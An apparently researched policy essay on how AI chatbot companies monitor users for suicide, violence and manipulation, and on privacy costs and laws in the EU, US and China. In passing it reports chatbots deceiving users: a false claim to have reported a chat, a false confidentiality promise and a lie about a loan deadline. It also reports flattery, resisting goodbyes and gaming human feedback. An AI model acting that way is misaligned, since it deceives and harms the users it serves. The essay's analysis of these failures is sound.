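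The software detected the conversations, and people considered what to do about them, so the remaining dispute is over the standard they applied. A rule that requires an imminent threat excludes someone who writes about violence for months without naming a day. Once he names one, a reviewer may have only hours to notice.

A lower standard would lead reviewers to report many more harmless people to the police, because far more people write about violence than commit it. Suppose that in a year 10,000 accounts describe violence vividly enough to reach a reviewer, and five of their owners will later attack someone. If reviewers refer four of those five and 2% of the others, the police receive about 204 reports and visit roughly 50 people for each future attacker among them. To catch the fifth, reviewers might have to refer 20% of the others, which would mean about 2,000 reports. These numbers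 are invented, but the same problem would arise with any realistic ones.

Many people would accept 200 police visits to stop four attacks, but it's less certain that the visits would stop them. An officer who arrives months before an attack may find no crime and no weapon, and have no grounds to act. So a call from OpenAI would have given the police a chance to prevent this shooting, but we can't conclude that they would have succeeded.

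Later reporting points to a more basic failure in ChatGPT's own responses. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a Mother Jones investigation which found that the shooter had discussed ideas of mass violence with ChatGPT for months and received very specific advice. ChatGPT could have refused to give that advice without anyone calling the police or reading a private message. OpenAI's new limits on details of past attacks are a step toward such refusals, but the company announced them only in October.

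### The argument over paternalism

Laura Reiley, Sophie Rottenberg's mother, argues for intervening when a user describes a specific suicide plan. Her daughter had a human therapist but confided instead in ChatGPT, using a therapist persona called Harry that she had found on Reddit. She told it that she would kill herself after Thanksgiving. Reiley told Crisis Now that a human therapist who heard a specific plan would have been ethically, and in many cases legally, obliged to act. She distinguishes such a plan from the much more common statement "I wish I were dead". A stated date would also have given reviewers time to respond.

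The comparison with a therapist has limits. A therapist knows the patient, can ask a follow-up question and has training in what to do next. A reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger, and that text may be fiction. These differences are reasons to involve someone qualified rather than leave the matter to a chatbot that can't phone anyone.

An opposing essay on the technology blog Techdirt agrees that the anger over the death of Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, is reasonable. But it argues that demands for accountability pushed OpenAI to announce that it would "spy on user conversations" and report people to the police, and that this response harms far more people than the original failure did.

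An alert could itself cause harm by revealing to a violent father that his daughter has been talking about him, or by sending armed officers to the home of a frightened man who only wanted to talk. Such mistakes also harm people who did nothing wrong and who may not be able to find out why the company flagged them.

People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they know about the alerts. Suppose that 1,000 suicidal users would tell it about their plans, and that alerting a contact each time would save ten of them. If 400 keep quiet because of the alerts, the system saves about six instead. It is still worth having on those numbers, unless talking to the chatbot or seeing its helpline message would have saved more than six of the 400. In that case, the alerts lead to more deaths than they prevent. If the chatbot tends to make suicidal people worse, as the lawsuits allege, keeping quiet may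 even protect them.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether confiding in a chatbot helps suicidal people or harms them, which nobody has established. It also depends on consent. Someone who nominates a friend while she is well has decided for herself what should happen in a crisis, so Trusted Contact is mostly not paternalistic. Parental alerts are easier to justify for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old. Police visits for suicidal adults are the hardest to defend, because the person hasn't agreed to them and an armed response can be dangerous. OpenAI's decision in 2025 not to refer suicidal adults to the police was therefore reasonable, but it makes the gentler options more important, and the tests suggest that parental alerts don't yet work reliably.

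Sam Altman has said that OpenAI relies on experts, and that the experts are unsure how best to handle these crises. Reiley rejected this answer. She wants OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died, Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Those conversations could show what warnings the users gave and how ChatGPT replied. To tell which warnings justify a call, researchers would also need conversations from people who wrote similar things and survived.

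## Privacy costs and systems nobody can monitor

Researchers could compare users who died with users who survived only if someone stored both groups' conversations for years. Monitoring for harm depends on intimate records like these and creates new ones, such as a suicide risk score, an age estimate or a note that the user seems to be losing touch with reality.

Users can rarely see these inferences, and many are wrong. At the medium threshold in the earlier example, seven out of eight flagged users had shown no suicidal signs. If the company stored every flag, all of those users would stay on its list. Age estimates affect even more people, because a company has to estimate every adult's age to find the teenagers who claim to be adults.

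A company may intend to use these records only for safety, but they can outlast the company.

### The Character.ai bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.ai, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The company's chief executive blamed high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and investors' worries about lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company announced that it wanted to sell or license substantially all of its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims.

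Those assets included its users' conversations, all of which the company stores on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats cover self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and some were with characters posing as therapists or physicians. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address and, if the company had flagged the user, to a risk score.

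The risk scores make the data more dangerous to the people in it, because a buyer could sort users by score instead of searching the chats for vulnerable ones. The attorney general didn't explain in the statement what the scores measure. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company had announced stronger monitoring of conversations as a safety measure earlier in 2026.

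The company's privacy policy said it did not sell users' personal information for money, but also allowed it to transfer personal data if the business was sold. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" for this reason. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, the company had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer.

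The chatbots promised much more than the policy did. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, reports that in a test by two consumer groups, a "therapist" character said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". This is the same kind of falsehood as ChatGPT's claim to have reported Allan Brooks's conversation. A monitor could catch it in the same way, because the statement is always false on a service that stores every chat.

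### What the states objected to

Forty attorneys general filed a notice two days after the bankruptcy, asking for protections in any sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the 48-page contract form for bidders contained none of the nine conditions the states had set. The states did persuade the court to order that a consumer privacy ombudsman be appointed to advise it on how a sale would affect users' privacy. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the official who oversees bankruptcy cases chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert.

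In late November, a larger group of 42 attorneys general objected that the auction's terms would not require the buyer to follow Character.ai's privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and would let it pass the data on without telling users or the court. They also objected to the lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November, the day before Character.ai selected it. Its contract named no parent company or investors. The states asked the court to reject this bidder and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

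The judge let Smirks and Pangs open the auction at $10 million, on condition that Character.ai reveal who was backing the bid. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the bid depended on a court order that would transfer the chats without asking users for further consent.

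Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a separate licence that covers some of the technology but no user data. The judge still has to approve both sales, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

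Character.ai denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says Smirks and Pangs will keep the app running, and that chats will move with the app so people can keep their characters and histories. It also says no accounts or data of under-18s will transfer.

Leaving out minors' data is a real concession to the states, but it protects only minors the company can identify. The exclusion may not cover teenagers who registered as adults, or a 19-year-old whose chats date from when she was 15. The company didn't say in its announcement how it will handle either case. Roughly 19 million accounts registered to adults also remain in the sale.

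The company has a point about continuity, because many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for years. But it could let each user decide whether their chats are transferred. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst whom Smalley interviewed, argues that customers should at least have to opt in before a seller transfers their data. Current users could agree the next time they opened the app. Most former users would not reply, so their chats would stay out of the sale.

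The states also pointed out in their October notice that a new owner could reverse Character.ai's voluntary restrictions on minors' access to some features (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The buyer could likewise stop any monitoring that the company does by choice, yet keep the risk scores it produced.

### Contractors who read chats to improve ChatGPT

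People also read conversations for reasons unrelated to user safety. In September 2026, Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and sometimes whole conversations. The leaked documents call this work Project Lily. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to help OpenAI improve its models. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it admits that some sensitive details get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

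Safety reviewers, by contrast, read flagged conversations to act on them. Suppose the woman who had quarrelled with her sister were using ChatGPT, and a contractor saw one of her chats. He might mark the reply as too flattering, which could improve a later model but wouldn't help her. A safety reviewer could do more for her, but only if the company could trace the conversation to her account.

Users may not notice the difference, because in both cases a stranger reads something they thought was private. The aims also overlap, since documents Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users knew a contractor might be analysing their chats.

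The confusion can damage safety monitoring. A user might accept a reviewer reading her messages if she seems to be in danger, but object to a contractor reading them to improve a product. If she believes one vague permission covers both, she may refuse both or stop confiding in the chatbot. A company could avoid this by asking for separate permissions and telling users when and why a person has read their chat.

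### Ways to collect less

Companies can reduce how much a monitor reveals about users. Each of the methods below also hides something that a monitor might need.

| Method | What it does | What the monitor can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Reports only totals or large groups, as Clio does | Which person is in danger, and problems too rare to form a group |
| Removing identifiers | Deletes names and account details from stored chats | Whom to help, and whether two chats came from the same person |
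| Differential privacy | Adds random noise to answers or totals | Who is affected, and small changes among few users |
| On-device detection | Runs the detector on the user's phone and sends the company little or nothing | The text behind a flag, so reviewers can't check it |
| Short retention | Deletes chats after days or weeks | Slow changes, and evidence of harm that emerges later |

Removing identifiers doesn't fully protect users' privacy. Saubestre points out that a detailed conversation can identify a person even without a name, especially if it lasts for months. A chat that mentions a rare illness, a twin sister and a job at a village school might fit only one woman in the country. If the company replaces her name with a code to follow her over time, anyone who recognises her in one chat can then read all the others.

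Differential privacy is a guarantee that changing one person's data can't change the probability of any result by more than a set factor. Suppose the developer of an app with 10,000 users wants to know how many of them neglect their friends because of it. A program on each phone works out the answer for its user and tosses a virtual coin. If the coin lands heads, the phone sends the true answer. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again to choose between yes and no, and sends the result.

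A user who neglects her friends therefore sends a yes 75% of the time, and anyone else does so 25% of the time, so the factor is 3. If 200 of 10,000 users are affected, the company can expect 2,600 yeses, with 150 from those users and 2,450 from the other 9,800. If nobody were affected, it would expect 2,500. Each affected user adds half a yes on average, so the company can estimate from the 100 extra yeses that about 200 users, or 2%, are affected.

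If someone stole these answers, they would learn little about any one person, because only 150 of the 2,600 yeses (6%) come from affected users. But the company couldn't tell whom to help either. Its estimate would have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.7%. With 1.2 billion users, the margin would shrink to about 0.005 points, which is small enough to measure a harm that affects 0.15% of them. The method therefore suits OpenAI much better than the maker of a small companion app.

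The protection also weakens each time the phone sends an answer based on new coin tosses. Over a year of weekly answers, a user's phone would send about 39 yeses if the user was affected throughout, and about 13 if the user was never affected. The company could then tell the two cases apart with near certainty. This is a serious limit because harm that builds up slowly most needs repeated measurement.

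A company can instead keep the true answers and add noise only to the totals it publishes. With the same factor of 3, a published total would usually be within three people of the true total. But the true answers would remain on the company's servers, and a later owner could read them.

On-device detection has a similar gap. A detector on a suicidal user's phone could show them a helpline without telling the company anything, but most AI agents run on the company's computers, so the company receives the messages anyway. Moving the detector to the phone does little for privacy unless the company also deletes the messages or moves the model there.

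Keeping chats for only a short time gives the clearest protection, because nobody can sell or leak a deleted chat. Character.ai had about 12 million monthly users worldwide but more than 21 million US accounts, so at least nine million US accounts were probably not in use. If the company had deleted old chats from the unused accounts, far less data would have been for sale, and the company could have monitored current users almost as well.

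The trade-off is harder for current users. If a company deletes chats after 30 days, two-thirds of the woman's three months of conversations about her sister are gone by the end, and a monitor can't compare the last quarter of them with the first. The company could keep one score a week and delete the text. Those twelve scores would reveal much less than 90 conversations, but they would still be a record of her mental state, like the risk scores in the Character.ai sale.

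### Whether a company has a duty to know

These methods give a company a respectable reason to know less about its users. The company might also welcome knowing less, because if it can't detect harm, it doesn't have to pay reviewers or explain why it failed to act. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a developer may not choose ignorance for those reasons.

A fiduciary must act in another person's interest, as a trustee does when managing a child's inheritance. Lange, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues that developers of AI assistants become fiduciaries when people use their products over a long period. The developer controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, and the user can't check whether those choices serve her. Employers also have power over their staff, but they aren't fiduciaries. The developer is one because it also designs the assistant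 to seem attentive and concerned for the user, which invites her to rely on it. Lange thinks this amounts to a promise, even if the developer denies it in the terms of service.

A fiduciary's duty of care includes finding out what she needs to know to make good decisions. A user who reads her conversation one exchange at a time can hardly notice a change that takes months, but the developer can see the pattern in its data. Lange concludes that a developer that could detect such harm but doesn't has failed in this duty, even if nobody could have prevented the harm.

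Lange limits the duty by allowing a developer to know less when it has designed its system to protect privacy. But the developer may not design the system to prevent itself from finding out what it ought to know, and then cite privacy as an excuse. The two systems could be technically identical, so he distinguishes them by the developer's reasons, and documented procedures should allow others to review those reasons. If a developer says that monitoring would cost too much, independent reviewers should be able to examine its data and cost estimates and publish what they find.

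A company's reasons are hard to establish, though. One decision can satisfy both engineers who care about privacy and lawyers who fear bad news, and the company can write its documents knowing that a reviewer may read them. How it uses chats for other purposes is better evidence. If it keeps chats to train models or choose ads but says privacy prevents it from checking them for harm, privacy probably isn't the reason. If it can't read them for any purpose, its explanation is much more believable. Even then, it would have no excuse for learning nothing, because it could run a survey like the coin-toss example or study chats that volunteers donate.

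The argument is also stronger for monitoring users as a group than for monitoring them individually, because a duty to know how a product affects its users in general doesn't establish a duty to watch each of them. Lange's first recommendation is to monitor large groups of users, which a company can do without identifying anyone. That would be enough to discover that an update had made a model more flattering and to withdraw the update. But one of his main examples is a vulnerable person who loses touch with reality over several weeks, and a company would have to monitor that person individually to help him.

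Lange acknowledges that the obligation to know is "also a form of power over the user", because the developer has to observe her more closely to see what she can't. He leaves open how the duty of care should be weighed against privacy, encryption and consent, which is a large gap. Doctors also have to learn intimate things about their patients, who accept this partly because doctors must keep what they learn secret. Confidentiality isn't one of the four duties Lange lists (loyalty, care, good faith and candour), although loyalty may imply it.

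On Lange's account, the duties belong to whoever controls the assistant, so a new owner who ran Character.ai would take them on. But he presents this as a standard for how companies should organise themselves, not as a legal remedy, and the attorneys general found nothing in the proposed contract that limited what the buyer could do with the data. A duty to know is therefore safe only with enforceable limits on how long a company keeps what it learns and who can receive it.

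It seems that adults should be able to refuse individual monitoring, as patients can refuse a test, but someone whose chatbot has convinced him that he is being watched might refuse because of the delusion that the monitor is meant to detect. One compromise is to ask users for consent when they sign up and delay any later change to their choice, much as some gambling sites delay requests to raise a spending limit. This would not help people who were already unwell when they joined.

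### Where monitoring can't reach

Some conversations never reach a company that could monitor them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. A start-up that runs such a model on its own servers can still monitor its customers, but when someone runs it on their own laptop, nobody else receives the conversation. Lange leaves open-weight models out of his argument because it is unclear whether the original developer, the person who runs the model or nobody would owe the duties.

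Running a model locally is also the best privacy protection available. If a Character.ai user had run a local model instead, none of his chats would have been in the auction. But he would have had no helpline banner or trusted contact unless he had set them up himself, and he could have retrained the model to agree with everything he said.

A developer also cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because every user reached it through OpenAI's servers. If it had published that version's weights, copies would still be in use. Developers of open-weight models therefore depend more on tests before release, despite the weaknesses described at the start. After release, they can learn about harm from surveys, complaints and donated chats. Makers of apps for running local models could also include a detector that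 works entirely on the device, though users could switch it off.

Some encrypted services can be monitored only in part. Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to the company, which then decrypts it so that the model can reply. These services go further and run the model inside sealed hardware that the operator can't inspect. A detector could run inside the same hardware and block a dangerous reply or show a helpline. But no reviewer could read the conversation, so the operator would struggle to find out how often the detector was wrong.

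Even if every company monitors its own service, each can miss a pattern that is spread across several. Suppose each of three apps alerts a reviewer when a user sends 15 worrying messages in a month. A woman who sends ten to each app that month has sent 30 in all without triggering an alert. If she moves to a new app each month, each company sees only a short episode. Moving between services can also help users, as it did when Allan Brooks asked Gemini about what ChatGPT had told him.

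A company's own figures can also mislead when users move between apps. In 2025, Character.ai stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Its data should then have shown a sharp fall in harm to teenagers from those conversations, whether they had given up companion chatbots or moved to a less careful competitor. Only research that follows the teenagers rather than their accounts could show which had happened.

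Companies could close the gap by sharing alerts about users, as banks sometimes do about suspected fraudsters. But a shared list of people who seem suicidal or deluded would be more sensitive than any one company's records, and most of the names on it might be there by mistake. Sharing would also flag people to a new service even if they had left the old one to escape being watched.

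## Laws that require monitoring and reporting

AI companies do most of their monitoring voluntarily and can stop it at any time. By December 2026, the EU, China, California and New York had made some monitoring compulsory, but their laws covered different products and harms. For example, an adult whose companion chatbot slowly cuts her off from her sister would get some protection in China, very little in the EU and almost none in California.

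### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulation by any kind of AI system, from a companion app to a shopping agent. The ban is in Article 5 and has applied since 2 February 2025. To prove a breach, a regulator has to show four things:

1. The system used subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. The technique materially distorted someone's behaviour, or aimed to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
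3. The person therefore took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision caused significant harm to that person, someone else or a group, or was reasonably likely to.

The budgeting agent's lie about the loan deadline meets the first condition. If the man would have refused the loan without the lie, it also meets the second and third, and the case then depends on how much the loan harmed him. The companion apps that resisted goodbyes would probably not meet the fourth condition, because a delay of a minute or two is hardly significant harm unless it happens often enough to damage someone's life.

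The Act's ban may cover a model that nobody told to manipulate, even though the word "purposefully" seems to exclude one. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban also recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, for example by gaming human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' models did. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

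A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability. The regulator has to show that the system materially distorted the person's behaviour, or aimed to, in a way that caused or was likely to cause significant harm, but not that it used a manipulative technique. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A pensioner in debt would qualify, but a 40-year-old who has just lost his wife might not, although he may be just as easy to exploit.

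Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has since added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, so they don't address manipulation.

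### Why most chatbots escape the EU's monitoring duties

Article 5 of the EU AI Act doesn't require companies to check whether their products manipulate people. The Act's monitoring duties are in other articles, and most apply only to "high-risk" systems.

In the Act, a "provider" puts a system on the market under its own name, so a start-up that sells a companion app built on another company's model is a provider. A "deployer" is an organization that uses a system in its work, such as a bank that uses one to score loan applicants.

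Under Article 26, the bank must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it discovers a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan.

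Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for an infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement.

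Few companion chatbots count as high-risk under the Act, so these rules rarely apply to them, though they would suit them well. The Act's main list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, covers areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and migration, but not companionship or general conversation. The budgeting agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk either, because it recommends loans but doesn't judge whether the man is creditworthy.

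The list includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. This definition may cover an app that detects sadness in a user's voice, but it doesn't cover one that detects sadness in what she types.

An AI system can also be high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its provider gives it. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression may be selling a medical device, but it probably isn't if it sells the same chatbot as a friend, even though users may confide the same things in both.

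Even for high-risk systems, the duties haven't started. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay the law's most consequential change. ComplexDiscovery gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

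The delay formally covers only sections 1 to 3 of chapter III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include Article 26 but not Articles 72 and 73. However, section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, Articles 72 and 73 have no systems to cover, so in practice they seem to be delayed too.

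### Duties for the most capable models

One set of EU duties does apply to the models behind the big consumer chatbots. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the leading models exceed. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

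The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains the law's requirements in more detail, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback or analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

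The Code defines harmful manipulation narrowly, as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This would cover a model that persuaded millions of voters of a lie, but not a chatbot that isolated one woman from her family. An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users is a less clear case, because it would affect hundreds of millions of people without pushing them in any one direction.

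The Code's rules on incidents are more useful to individual users. Signatories have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. If OpenAI had good reason to think ChatGPT had contributed to a user's suicide in France, it would have to tell the AI Office, even though ChatGPT isn't a high-risk system. Neither the Act nor the Code requires developers to publish these reports.

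This duty has a gap when one company builds the model and another sells the app. Article 55 requires the developer to report incidents, but if a start-up runs a companion app on the model, the start-up has the conversations and the developer doesn't. The start-up usually has no duty to report under that article. Signatories must give such companies a way to report incidents, but the companies don't have to use it.

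### California's laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts customer service bots, video game characters and some voice-activated devices. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how the company markets it.

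*AB 2023 (Wicks)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) summarises the duties of operators, the companies that offer chatbots. An operator can't let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

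From July 2027, operators will also have to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*, operators must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals in the previous year.

That number will be hard to interpret. In the earlier example with 1.2 billion users, a company that referred everyone it flagged would make about 13.7 million referrals a week at the medium threshold and 2.6 million at the high one, even though the same people were in danger in both cases. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't require companies to report their detectors' error rates. Without those rates, the state can't tell a product with many suicidal users from one with a sensitive detector.

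California passed a much longer law in September 2026. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, protects users under 18. California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* records votes of 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, and the governor signed it on 10 September. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), contains several duties that start on 1 July 2027:

- Operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable measures against those risks.
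- They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively, expressing romantic interest in them, discouraging breaks or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.
- Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot can't use memories of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for older teenagers, and children can use it for only one hour at a time and two hours a day.
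- Anyone must be able to report a child safety incident directly to the operator.

If there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, the law as signed lets the operator give the child an easy way to contact a crisis line instead of notifying a parent. This is weaker than the duty to notify a parent that the law's supporters describe in their press release. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must then also keep the relevant records for at least three years.

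The duty to respond to a threat also begins only when the operator "determines" that one exists. If a detector misses the danger, as OpenAI's may have done in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, the operator has no duty to notify anyone, even if the danger would be obvious to a human reader. A regulator could still argue that the protocol was inadequate, but the law sets no minimum accuracy for the detector.

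An earlier parallel bill, AB 2023, would have required more monitoring. In April 2026, it proposed risk assessments based on data from actual use, notices to parents within 24 hours and annual audits. The legislators behind AB 2023 and SB 1119 then joined forces, and the final law contains none of these three requirements. Operators must notify parents "as soon as practicable" and undergo audits every two years, starting by 2029. Those with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. Character.ai's entire business sold for about $32 million, so most companion apps will probably be exempt until then.

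Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) describes California's risk assessments as annual, but the legislative text ties them to releases. Assessments at release would help with a sudden change like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which would probably count as a substantial modification. They would help less with a harm that develops slowly in a product that hasn't changed.

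SB 1119 also appears to leave a gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the replacement duties start six months later. From January to July 2027, California may therefore have no companion chatbot rule that requires three-hour reminders for minors, though the crisis protocol for all users stays in force.

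### New York's two laws

New York has regulated AI companions since 5 November 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a human relationship that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions without being prompted, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must have all three features to be covered, so a company might avoid the law by removing one. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so whether it covers ChatGPT is less clear than it is under SB 243.

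New York requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service when they detect either. Operators must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Unlike in California, companies don't have to report anything to the state, and the law gives users no right to sue.

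The reminders address only confusion about whether the user is talking to an AI system. Allan Brooks, for example, knew that he was talking to one but mistakenly believed what it told him.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026 that goes much further for minors. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 kinds of feature that companies can't offer to minors or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. These include flattery, emotional appeals, encouraging secrecy and putting engagement ahead of safety. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The bill's text gives a start date of 1 January 2027, although Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave 1 June.

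The law became stricter about flattery as it moved through the legislature. The first version, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), banned only replies that put flattery ahead of the user's safety. It also gave injured users a right to sue, which the final law left out.

One of the 12 bans could make monitoring harder. It prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental or physical health that is more than 12 hours old or comes from an earlier conversation. OpenAI's safety summaries give ChatGPT this kind of information, such as a user's recent mention of suicide. California's SB 1119 avoids the problem because its limit on memory exempts information needed to keep the child safe. Unless New York's attorney general adds a similar exemption through regulations, a company might break the law by using an earlier conversation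 to recognize that a teenager is in danger.

### China's duty to detect and intervene

China imposes the broadest duty to monitor individual users. On 10 April 2026, five government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and style of communication to offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they include anti-addiction provisions and extra protection for children and elderly people. Customer service bots and work assistants are exempt if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

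The full text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), bans two harms that Western laws mostly don't address for adults. A service may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, or use psychological manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that damage their interests. It also may not continue the conversation to stop a user from leaving, so the pleading replies that De Freitas and colleagues found would be illegal.

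The required response depends on what the company finds:

- If a user shows extreme mood swings, the chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help.
- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the service must remind them prominently, for example in a pop-up, that an AI wrote the replies.
- If a user is clearly in a life-threatening state or faces a major financial loss, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

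Every user also gets a reminder after each two hours of continuous use.

The Standard's *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human like interaction* reports that China's draft rules would have required companies to intervene when users showed signs of addiction, whereas the final rules require only a pop-up reminding users that they're talking to an AI. Users who love a chatbot usually know this already, so the reminder may achieve little.

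The response to a crisis is much more intrusive. Companies must ask users for an emergency contact when they register, while OpenAI's Trusted Contact is optional. Suppose a Chinese service has 100 million weekly users, and the same share are suicidal as in OpenAI's estimate. With the very high threshold from the earlier example, it would contact the families of 90,000 suicidal people each week, miss 60,000 others and wrongly alarm about 10,000 families. With the high threshold, it would miss only 30,000 but wrongly alarm nearly 100,000 families. The rules require companies to protect privacy but don't set an acceptable error rate.

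China's rules require companies to assess the safety of their services at launch and when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, among other occasions. Companies must send the results to the provincial internet regulator, including how they identify people in crisis and how long people use the service. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), which would be small for a big company, but regulators can also order the company to stop offering the service.

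In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the rules for unclear definitions and for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable users. They want companies to consider a person's mental state as well. That would protect a depressed 30-year-old better than a rule about children and the elderly, but the company would have to learn more about him.

### Laws about catastrophes

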